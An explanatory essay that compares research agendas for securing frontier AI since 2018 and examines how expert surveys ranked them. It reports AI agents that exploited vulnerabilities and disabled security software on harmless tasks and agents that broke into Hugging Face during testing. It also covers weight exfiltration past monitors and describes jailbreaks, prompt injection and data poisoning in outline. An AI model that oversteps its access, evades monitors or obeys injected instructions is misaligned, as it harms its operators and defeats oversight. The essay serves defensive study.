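# Which research areas matter most for securing advanced AI systems

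## What does securing an advanced AI system involve?

AI security means defending AI systems against attackers and defending everyone else against attacks that AI makes possible. Specialists worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few private companies build these systems, and businesses and governments increasingly use them to write software, manage infrastructure and support decisions.

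Much of the work is ordinary computer security, such as passwords, locked server rooms and staff checks. Some of it is new because AI systems differ from other software. A model's behaviour comes from training instead of being programmed line by line. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers until the model's output fits a huge body of examples, so an attacker who can tamper with the examples can tamper with the behaviour. The finished model also takes instructions in plain language from almost anyone, and it increasingly uses tools to act on them.

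### What there is to protect

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others, puts the research and development behind frontier models' weights at billions of dollars.

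The know-how behind the weights is also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while using a stolen training method still takes chips, data and engineers. But the thief can apply the method to every model that follows. Methods are also harder to guard, because weights can be kept on a few well-defended servers, while methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Experts at the RAND team's workshop pointed out that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

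Training data needs protection partly because it may contain private records. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ways to recover such records by querying the finished model, or to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. The data also shapes the model, so tampering with it does damage even if no data is stolen.

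The service, meaning the computers and software that receive users' requests and return the model's answers, also needs to be secured. An attacker can send it requests that take a lot of computation until it slows down, or use it at the owner's expense.

The newest asset to secure is the credentials that companies give to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. To do this, it often needs passwords and API keys (secret strings that one program uses to prove to another that it has permission to access it). Anyone who steals these credentials gets the access they provide. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, lists them among the secrets to defend, along with the agent's stored memory and its users' private data.

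### Who the attackers are

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a 2024 RAND study in which researchers counted 38 distinct routes of attack. The study covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals looking for money to state operations with very large resources.

In a case from the summer of 2026, a criminal attack tool tried to use a decoy that researchers at the security company Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the tool's operators sent the decoy their entire working instructions, which told the model to scan the internet for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval, and the owner of a real model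 would have paid for the computing. The decoy executed none of this, so the case is evidence of what the operators attempted but not much evidence of how often they succeed. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people or programs looking for exposed models, trying stolen API keys or probing for configuration files.

Insiders are people with legitimate access who steal, sabotage or help an attacker under coercion. Their access already puts them past most defences. Gekker and colleagues cite the 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage and the theft of confidential AI technology. Staff can also leak information accidentally, in a conference talk or over drinks. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought human routes like these were highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

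States have more money and patience than criminals, and they can recruit or plant insiders. The US intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment named AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services.

The last attacker on the list is the AI agent itself. An agent working inside a company may already have broad permissions and access to the private network, which a human intruder would spend weeks trying to get. Gekker and colleagues cite experiments by Irregular in which agents given harmless tasks ran into obstacles and began exploiting vulnerabilities and disabling security software, in some cases without any malicious instruction.

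### Three tasks with one name

People use the phrase "AI security" for three jobs that call for different tools.

One part of securing an advanced AI system is protecting it from attackers. This part is the closest to conventional computer security. Outsiders want to steal or corrupt the company's valuable assets, and defenders try to stop them with encryption, access controls, vetting and other measures.

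Securing advanced AI also involves keeping attackers from using it. Capable models are dual use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. A model that can find a flaw in a program so that its maker can fix it can also find that flaw for an attacker. Developers try to block harmful uses while allowing beneficial ones by controlling what goes into the training data, what the model may output and who may have an account. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that all of these controls rest on assumptions about attackers' resources and abilities, and that these assumptions become less reliable as capable agents spread.

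The remaining job is to contain AI agents that attack the systems they run on. The defender limits what an agent can access, monitors what it does, and designs its environment so that one misbehaving agent can do only limited damage.

Doing one of these jobs well does not take care of the others. A company could keep its weights secure and still rent the model to a criminal with a stolen credit card. If it trained the model to refuse every criminal but lost the weights to a foreign intelligence service, the service's engineers would train the refusals away. An agent can also wreck its host's network with no outsider involved. But the jobs do overlap. The operators Symantec observed wanted to steal access to one victim's AI to attack other victims, so better security on the first victim's server would have helped prevent both the theft and the attacks.

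Gekker and colleagues define AI security to include all three jobs, as well as security standards and the use of AI to strengthen defences. Some other writers use the term for the role of AI in national security strategy, so two officials who promise money for AI security may have unrelated projects in mind.

### Following one model from training to deployment

A company building a frontier model begins by collecting text, much of it from the public internet, where anyone can publish. This makes the model vulnerable to data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A subtle form of poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. In an image classifier, the trigger can be a small square of white pixels. Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance, because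 a competent attacker picks something that almost never appears in normal use.

Next the engineers write the training code, using packages that strangers maintain, as all programmers do. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of self-spreading malware that moved through such packages in May and June 2026. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages. OpenAI confirmed that this wave had reached two employees' devices and that the attackers had taken a limited amount of credential material. The article doesn't suggest that they got near a model, but attackers commonly steal credentials first and then use them to reach something more valuable.

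Once training ends, the weights are files that someone can copy. The company's researchers and some of the people who run its servers need access to the files to do their jobs. The weights could leak through any of these people or servers, and so could the training method, which is also exposed in many other places.

Before release, the company orders red teaming, which means authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The testers try to get the model to help with crimes and to break into the servers around it. They may also switch off some of the model's refusals to learn the worst it could do, which is itself risky. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running in a test of this kind broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Business Standard's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent signals new phase in cybersecurity risks* quotes OpenAI as expecting such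 incidents to become more common.

Once the model is on sale through an online service, strangers can send it any request they like. Some will attempt a jailbreak, a request worded to get around the model's restrictions. The operators in the Symantec case, for example, told the model that reading files full of passwords was ordinary development work, and banned words such as "illegal" from its replies. Others will attempt model extraction, which involves sending large numbers of questions to infer details of the model's design or its weights from the answers, without a break-in.

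Finally, a customer turns the model into an agent and connects it to the office e-mail. An attacker sends the office a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the last ten invoices to the attacker's address. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. It works because the model receives the customer's instructions and the stranger's e-mail as one input and may obey the wrong part. The attacker has not touched the weights, the training data or the company's servers. If the agent also holds keys to the database of the customer hosting it, hidden instructions can make it attack that database too.

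### How the field grew

A decade ago, hardly any of this would have counted as AI security. Research at the time, called adversarial machine learning, was mainly about fooling classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Vassilev and colleagues describe well-known cases in which altered images made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes and made software read stop signs as speed limit signs. Researchers were also already studying data poisoning. But Gekker and colleagues point out that researchers assumed a model was a narrow part of a larger system, with a bounded job such as recognising images or flagging fraud. At worst, an attacker could make the model do that job badly.

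The assumption stopped holding with the arrival of general-purpose language models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Gekker and colleagues attribute the wider meaning of AI security to three changes. First, models became worthwhile targets for spy agencies, because an organisation may now use one model for customer service, programming and data analysis, and a failure in the model can spread to all of them. Second, models became useful both to attackers, for finding vulnerabilities, and to defenders, for reviewing code. Third, they began to act autonomously, with access to infrastructure. Each change added or greatly enlarged one of the three jobs.

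The older research is still relevant. Prompt injection resembles the doctored stop sign in that an outsider who controls part of the input can control the output, although the output can now do more.

### An adversary who adapts

AI safety and AI security both aim to prevent harm from AI, and many people use the names interchangeably. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise garbles the text, the number no longer matches and Bob notices. The checksum is useless against an attacker, who can change the message and compute a new number to match. To detect tampering, Alice needs a number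 that nobody can compute without a secret key.

The same gap limits how much a test can prove. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million, it will do very well on a test with randomly chosen questions. But an attacker will search for that one question and, once he finds it, can ask it as often as he likes. Lin and colleagues also describe a cycle in which a developer patches one weakness and the patch opens another, such as a subtler way past the defences against prompt injection. A defence's measured success rate therefore covers only the attacks that people had tried by the time it was measured.

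Misbehaving agents do not fit neatly into this division between safety and security. If an agent breaks out of its test environment because that was the easiest way to finish its assignment, nobody intended an attack, so the failure belongs to safety by Lin and colleagues' definition. Gekker and colleagues instead treat containment as security. That seems more practical, since an agent that looks for ways around an obstacle tests a defence much as a human intruder would. Gekker and colleagues also expect most work on agents directed by an attacker to help when there is no human attacker.

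### Why there have to be priorities

Few organisations have the staff or budget to work on all of this at once. In *Expert Survey*, a study led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) name three obstacles to research: too little funding, too few researchers with the right skills, and uncertainty about which work would reduce risk the most for a given effort. Users of AI are short of capacity too. In a World Economic Forum survey cited by Gekker and colleagues, 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

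Experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated eight research areas as highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would bring significant progress in them. Several of the eight are ordinary security engineering, such as controlling access and checking software and hardware from suppliers.

Some of the work is slow for reasons that have little to do with research. Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company could defend itself against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year and against highly sophisticated ones in two to three. For the best-funded state attackers, the top of RAND's five-level scale, they estimate at least five years, and only with government help. These estimates are judgements and could be wrong by a good deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify physical facilities, staff vetting programmes and supplier verification as sources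 of delay, and they advise companies that may one day need the strongest protection to start planning for these now. A company that waits until a state is visibly trying to steal its model weights could remain vulnerable for five years or more.

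## Which research areas have been proposed as priorities since 2018?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) proposed four priority areas for research. It also presented the conclusions of a two-day workshop, held in Oxford in February 2017, on how people might use AI to do harm. The researchers who attended included specialists in cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The paper's 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, companies and a digital rights group, and they believed that nobody had yet analysed the subject comprehensively.

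Their subject was broader than AI security is today because it included drone attacks and political threats such as mass surveillance and automated propaganda. It was also narrower, because they considered only harm that a person or organisation intended, and only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. This excluded accidents and AI systems that acted against their owners without orders from anyone.

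### The four areas of 2018

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) lists "learning from and with the cybersecurity community" as its first research area. Red teaming is the main practice it recommends borrowing, and workshop participants considered it clearly valuable. Open questions included who should be responsible for the exercises and whether a red team could find most of the serious flaws in a system with so many ways in.

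They were less sure about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. They thought it might at least work for parts of an AI system, especially the hardware. Engineers had already done this for a compiler and the core of an operating system, but many at the workshop doubted that it would work for anything as complex as a modern AI system.

The same area included the disclosure of flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker before publishing, to allow time for a fix. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should adopt this custom, and what would count as a patch for an AI model, which has no faulty line of code to correct. They also wanted forecasts of which AI advances would help attackers, and standard tools for testing models. They asked whether chips could protect models from theft, and one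 idea from the workshop was a chip that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it without first deleting the original. Brundage and colleagues knew of no secure processors developed specifically for AI.

The second area was openness. Machine learning researchers in 2018 published a large share of their work online, often with the code. The authors asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings, and suggested four things to study:

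- assessing the risks of a result before publishing it
- "central access", in which customers use an AI system on the provider's computers and never receive its technical details
- sharing sensitive results only with organisations that meet certain conditions, such as good information security
- borrowing rules from other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology

Central access is an early version of what people now call structured access. The provider can limit how fast customers use the system and can ban harmful uses in its terms. The paper also lists drawbacks: attackers might reconstruct the model from its answers, and a few providers would gain a lot of power. Some people at the workshop thought that concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI.

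Brundage and colleagues described openness as a scale running from a vague description of a result, through an outline of the method, to the full code with a trained model and a tutorial. The more a researcher publishes, the less skill and computing power a stranger needs to reproduce the result. Openness helps honest researchers as much as criminals, so the authors didn't propose a policy, but they warned companies against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial.

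The third area was "a culture of responsibility" among AI researchers and their employers. It covered ethics teaching, ethical standards, whistleblower protection and the stories that people in the field tell about it. The authors acknowledged that they had little evidence in this area. They knew of no long-term research on whether ethics teaching changes AI researchers' later decisions, and they worried that companies might sign ethical statements for show.

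The last area, "technological and policy solutions", was a broad category that included techniques for protecting privacy, ways to distribute AI-based defences widely, and new laws, such as changing the legal definition of hacking to cover data poisoning. It also included the question of whether governments could usefully monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI.

### Numbers without a ranking

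Brundage and colleagues numbered the four areas but did not rank them. On the second day of the workshop, some participants voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable. The organisers used the vote to decide what the report should focus on, but the appendix that mentions it does not give the results.

The authors were cautious because they described their work as exploratory and preferred to suggest subjects for study rather than make detailed proposals that might prove unworkable. They also recorded "many disagreements" among themselves, which they expected to last until real attacks supplied more data. They expected defences to succeed roughly where solutions are visible and suit existing incentives, but they didn't use this to rank priorities.

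What they did agree on was four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
2. AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let concerns about misuse influence what they study, and warn the people affected when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should import good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
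4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, businesses and the public.

The first two addressed a self-reinforcing problem that workshop participants had described. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules. Researchers who fear such rules, or damage to their field's reputation and funding, may avoid discussing misuse, which leaves policymakers with nobody to learn from.

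### Lists for different readers

Later lists are harder to compare with this one than they look, because different people wrote them for different purposes.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives a company's view of how to protect its own property. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* identified model weights as the main concern. OpenAI's post starts from the problem that weights are of almost no use offline, because customers need to send requests to the model and researchers need to train it further. A secret such as a cryptocurrency key, by contrast, can be kept on a machine with no internet connection.

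OpenAI proposed six measures:

- chips that keep weights encrypted until the moment of use
- networks that isolate AI systems from the internet and from other customers of the same data centre
- stricter physical security at data centres, possibly with remote "kill switches" to cut off or wipe a site
- audits designed for AI
- AI tools for defenders
- continuing research on how to break the other five, with enough overlap that one failure isn't fatal

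Several of these defences depend on other companies, so the post is partly a request to suppliers. OpenAI can't build encrypted processing into chips it buys from someone else, and it might need to keep out a cloud provider's own technicians. A later OpenAI post, *Security on the path to AGI*, names much the same kinds of defence, including access controls, monitoring and cryptographic protection.

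*Our Research Agenda*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in May 2025, covers six domains of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, the resilience of society and AI's influence on people. It also covers three kinds of solution, which the institute calls safeguards, control and alignment. Safeguards are technical measures against misuse and tampering. Control means containing AI systems that might act against their operators, and alignment means making systems that don't try to cause harm.

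The AI Security Institute says it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also favours solutions that a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver, so a subject may be missing from the agenda because somebody else should do the work. The institute doesn't rank its subjects, describes the document as a snapshot, and says that it can't publish everything it does. In a separate list of research questions on alignment, it warns readers not to judge an entry's importance by its length.

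Two international documents from the same period are less useful for choosing between areas of security. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, which researchers from several countries drew up after a conference in Singapore, lists technical research priorities for AI safety as a whole. It sorts them into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use, and security is one subject among many. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It doesn't recommend particular policies. A funder can use it to find gaps in the evidence but will have to decide alone which to fill first.

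The agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026 is the most practical of the later lists. They wrote it for people deciding what to work on or pay for, and each of its 18 areas comes with suggested projects. It is also the only one of these lists based on numerical scores from experts. The areas fall under four themes:

- **Strategy and policy:** a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, security standards, analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society, a public hub of security resources, and agreed terminology.
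- **Cooperation between government and companies:** joint investment, government background checks for sensitive staff, the sharing of information about threats and incidents, and plans for responding to incidents.
- **Engineering:** confidential computing (hardware that protects data and code even during use), AI that writes more secure code, audits of AI companies, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, and specifications for top-level red teaming.
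- **AI agents:** permissions for what agents may do, formal verification, risk management, and the study of how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on.

### What lasted, what disappeared and what is new

The table compares the four areas from 2018 with three later lists. The last row covers a subject that the 2018 areas did not include.

| Area in Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | OpenAI, 2024 | AI Security Institute, 2025 | Gekker and colleagues, 2026 | Outcome |
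|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from computer security | Encrypted chips, isolated networks, data centre security, audits | Attacks on safeguards to test them | Red teaming, confidential computing, weight module, audits, incident response | Persisted and grew |
| Openness | None | Misuse of open-weight models | None | Mostly vanished |
| Culture of responsibility | None | None | Background checks, training materials in the resource hub | Shrank to vetting and training |
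| Technological and policy solutions | AI for cyber defence | Advice to governments, international protocols | Deterrence, standards, joint investment, secure code | Persisted, with a larger role for the state |
| Not covered: AI that attacks its host | None | Control, tests of autonomous systems | Agent permissions, risk management, study of AI as attacker | Added |

Computer security has remained a priority most consistently. Secure hardware appears on the 2018 list as a question, on OpenAI's list as a technology just reaching the market, and on the 2026 list as two separate areas. Formal verification also remains a priority despite the doubts raised in 2017, though its aim is more modest. Gekker and colleagues want proof that an AI system can't take certain dangerous actions, such as sending its own weights off-site. This is a smaller task than proving that the whole system behaves as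 intended.

The policy work has changed more. In 2018 it was mostly about how the law should deal with people who misuse AI. By 2026 companies held assets that foreign intelligence services wanted, and the proposals included threatening the governments behind those services with sanctions and publicly funding defences that no company could justify commercially. None of the later lists in the table has an area for privacy or for monitoring hardware, talent, code and data, both of which were proposed in 2018.

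None of the 18 areas in the 2026 agenda is about open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, although the agenda's references include an article on the Chinese military's use of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Many of the proposals, such as the weight module and the background checks, are meant to keep secret weights secret, so they can do nothing about a model that is already public.

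The omission is only weak evidence that openness has stopped mattering. Experts scored 68 possible projects for the agenda, and Gekker and colleagues list only the 20 that scored highest, so the other 48 may have included work on open-weight models. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, treats the misuse of these models as a research problem. Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so the institute is studying whether developers could remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release, for instance by filtering the training data. It says it doesn't yet know whether any workable solution exists.

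Openness may also have dropped off some lists because one proposed answer, central access, had been adopted. In 2018 companies already sold services such as image recognition this way, and the open question was whether the same arrangement could limit misuse. By the time of its 2024 post, OpenAI sold its models through central access, so it had no need to list it as a priority. Its new problem was theft, because a model that the owner keeps to itself is worth stealing. Much of the later work on protecting weights follows from the choice of central access, one of the answers that Brundage and colleagues had put forward.

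Culture has nearly disappeared from the 2026 agenda, where it appears mainly as staff vetting, with some educational material in the resource hub. The 2018 proposals were meant to encourage researchers to think about misuse, change their plans because of it and speak up when something was wrong. Vetting instead checks whether those researchers might be spies. An organisation might well need both, but vetting doesn't give staff a safe way to report that a manager is ignoring a security problem. Whistleblower protection, the 2018 idea closest to that need, isn't among the 18 areas.

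Attacks by AI agents are a new priority compared with 2018, but the AI Security Institute had listed them a year before the 2026 agenda. The institute had built a test of whether an AI system could copy out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system noticing. Its control team planned to study agents inside AI companies that steal weights, passwords and other secrets, run unauthorised copies of a model or sabotage safety research. It considered companies' controls at the time minimal, and perhaps sufficient only because the models were still limited.

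Brundage and colleagues had come close to the idea when they wrote that someone might hack a powerful system and give it dangerous new goals, but in their scenario a person is always behind the attack. Some of that thinking remained in 2026. The project description that experts scored had a model attacking its host "autonomously (at the direction of an attacker)", so it is unclear whether they were rating a model that attacks on its own or one that someone has hijacked. The finished agenda covers agents that become the threat themselves.

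## How do experts rank the areas, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

Two studies have used experts' ratings to rank work on securing advanced AI systems. O'Brien and colleagues ranked technical research areas in May 2025, and Gekker and colleagues ranked a mixture of technical and policy projects for their agenda of July 2026. Both groups asked experts how important each piece of work was and how hard it would be. But they asked different kinds of expert and calculated their rankings differently, and some of the results depend heavily on the calculation used.

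### What $10 million could achieve

O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 technical areas in AI reliability and security, sorted into 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas, starting with people whose papers they had picked as examples of work in each area, and 53 responded. Each respondent chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated their agreement with two statements about the areas in those categories, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

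The statement on importance was that solving an area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The researchers averaged the answers and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These five areas came top:

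| Place | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with building weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deceiving, plotting, persuading and knowing when it is being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
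| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The top-ranked area is forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. Three of the others test whether a model can help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, deceive and manipulate people, or carry out a cyberattack. This research can reveal a danger, but a developer who learns from a test that its model can break into networks still has to keep the model away from criminals, which requires the security engineering that ranked much lower.

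| Area | Importance | Tractability | Place by promise, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
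| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |

On importance alone, access control would tie for third place, and confidential computing and supply chain integrity would tie for seventh. They rank lower overall because respondents doubted, though in most cases only mildly, that $10 million would achieve much. A 3 on this scale means "neutral", so the average respondent leaned towards thinking that even this budget would bring real progress on confidential computing. Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which share one entry, scored lower on both measures (3.75 and 3.25) and came 51st.

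Someone who thinks $10 million is too little to fix access control may well think $500 million would be enough, but the survey didn't include that question. O'Brien and colleagues took the size of the budget into account in their advice. They recommend that funders with less than $10 million and less than two years pay for tests of dangerous capabilities and tools to monitor agents, and that larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years take on supply chains and confidential computing. Their ranking by promise is therefore a guide for funders with little money and time. A government that used it as a general ranking would underfund some of the areas that respondents considered most important.

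### Three or four people per area

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, about five for each area. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one more person had answered "neutral", the average would have dropped to 4.5 and the area would have fallen to joint fourth. The second-place ranking is also based on three people's ratings.

The researchers left out 29 areas that had two ratings or fewer on either question, including every area in the categories of privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability. These areas have no score because hardly anyone who answered the survey worked on them, so their absence doesn't mean they scored badly.

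The areas are also hard to compare because no panel rated the whole list. If people who study AI agents are more enthusiastic about their subject than people who study hardware are about theirs, agents will outrank hardware for that reason alone. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that having everyone rate their own field would make this bias roughly even across fields, but they could not check this because the survey was anonymous. They report on the survey's web page that 52 of the 53 experts found at least one area both important and tractable, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because people tend to think this about the area they have chosen to work in.

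Few respondents seem to have been security specialists. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% gave their field as machine learning or computer science, and only one worked mainly for a government. No area in the category "Cybersecurity for AI models" got more than four ratings, and none in the category on hardware and infrastructure got more than seven.

The hardware raters also disagreed with each other a lot. Variance, a measure of disagreement, is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and grows as the ratings spread out. Data centre security had a combined variance of 2.21 across the two questions, the third highest in the survey, and four of the ten most disputed areas were about hardware. Its average scores (4.14 and 3.43) therefore combine ratings from people who thought the work was vital and people who didn't. Research on detecting a model's hidden abilities came sixth, with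 16 raters and a variance of only 0.29. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, also with little disagreement. These two results also come from people rating their own field, so I hesitate to give them more weight than the top three places.

The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains a slip. O'Brien and colleagues say that every area on it averaged at least 4 on both questions, but safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and the mechanistic understanding of how language models reason (3.50) fall short on tractability. The list is actually the 15 areas with the highest promise scores. Applying the stated rule would replace these two with research on how agents communicate and research on accommodating several value systems at once. Neither change affects security much.

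### Two lists of ten

Gekker and colleagues used fewer people and a more elaborate procedure. They sent 30 interview invitations, conducted five interviews and used these to compile a preliminary list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met for a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, and the organisers merged the duplicates, leaving 68. The participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5 on their own before discussing their reasons in small groups.

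Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, estimated how much effort each project would take, counting difficulty and coordination as well as money. Two researchers then searched public sources for existing efforts on each project, leaving out anything too small to make substantial progress, such as student projects. The team combined the three numbers in a formula:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

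The "+ 1" stands for the new effort a reader might start. If three groups are already working on a project, a newcomer would be the fourth and would be credited with a quarter of the project's value. This accounts for neglectedness, the idea that money does more good where little work is being done.

The team published the ten most important areas and the ten most cost-effective ones. They merged three similar projects on sharing information into one row, so that row has three scores.

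| Priority area | Place for importance | Place for cost-effectiveness | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 1 | | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Information and incident sharing | 2 | 6 | 46.75, 37.89, 32.50 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.59 |
| Permissions for AI agents | 3 | | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | | 42.73 | 0.02 |
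| AI that writes more secure code | 5 | | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| Public-private partnerships | 6 | | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Audits of AI companies and systems | 7 | left off | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof module for weights | 8 | | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Formal verification | 9 | | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Risk management for AI agents | 10 | 4 | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Resource hub | | 1 | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Specifications for top-level red teaming | | 2 | 18.00 | 1.27 |
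| Incident response plans | | 3 | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Study of AI attacking its host | | 5 | 29.13 | 0.65 |
| Security standards | | 7 | 32.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis of effects on society | | 8 | 13.18 | 0.53 |
| Standard taxonomy | | 9 | 15.20 | 0.51 |
| Government background checks | | 10 | 24.20 | 0.48 |

The two lists have little in common. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes the cost-effective priorities as foundational and says many of the most important ones are also among the hardest to carry out.

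Audits had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, and before the merging they were the only project in the top ten on both measures. The team still left them off the cost-effectiveness list, although two other areas appear on both lists. A funder who reads only that list will miss the project with the best claim to being both important and cost-effective.

### How one rating can decide first place

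The importance scores in the table are far above 5 because Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings before averaging them. A rating of 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. They based these numbers on the descriptions in the raters' guide.

Suppose ten experts all give a project a 4. Its importance score is 10. If three experts give another project a 5 and seven give it a 3, its score is (3 × 100 + 7 × 1) ÷ 10 = 30.7, about three times as high, even though its plain average is lower (3.6 against 4.0). The importance score roughly tracks how many experts gave a 5.

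There's a reasonable argument for stretching the scale. Some projects may be worth ten times as much as others, and an ordinary five-point scale can't show that. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, for example, a 5 means the respondent strongly agrees that the work would reduce risk significantly, even if they think the reduction would be enormous. But Gekker and colleagues had so few raters that stretching the scale gives individual raters a great deal of power over the results. They acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, and they publish the standard deviation of each score (another measure of spread), which lets readers calculate how large the effect is.

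The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance. Its published figures fit only one set of ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2. This means that nine of the 14 participants rated it. If one of the 5s had been a 4, its score would have fallen from 46.89 to 36.89, and it would have dropped to seventh among the original projects.

The resource hub, which ranks first for cost-effectiveness, is a more extreme case. Its figures are consistent with 12 ratings: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. Their average is 2.75, below the middle of the scale. After conversion, the ratings add up to 105 points, 100 of which come from the single 5. If that person had given a 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 instead of 8.75, its cost-effectiveness would have been about 0.33 instead of 2.29, and it would have dropped out of the top ten.

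### The part of the formula that decides the ranking

The cost-effectiveness list has another weakness, unrelated to the conversion. Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one. For the resource hub this is 8.75 ÷ 2.29, or about 3.8. For confidential computing it is 42.73 ÷ 0.02, or about 2,100. The second figure is rough because a score printed as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the true value is between about 1,700 and 2,850.

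Importance varies only about fivefold across the published table, from 8.75 to 46.89. The formula's denominator varies at least 400-fold, so it largely determines the ranking. Even if every rater had given confidential computing a 5, it would have scored about 0.05, a tenth of the cutoff for the list.

This is a problem because the bottom half rests on seven people's estimates and a count of public projects. The published score tables also don't separate the effort an area requires from the efforts already under way, so readers can't tell how much of the 2,100 comes from each. If confidential computing scores badly because many companies are already working on it, a new funder should probably go elsewhere, but if the reason is that the work is difficult, a large funder may be what it needs.

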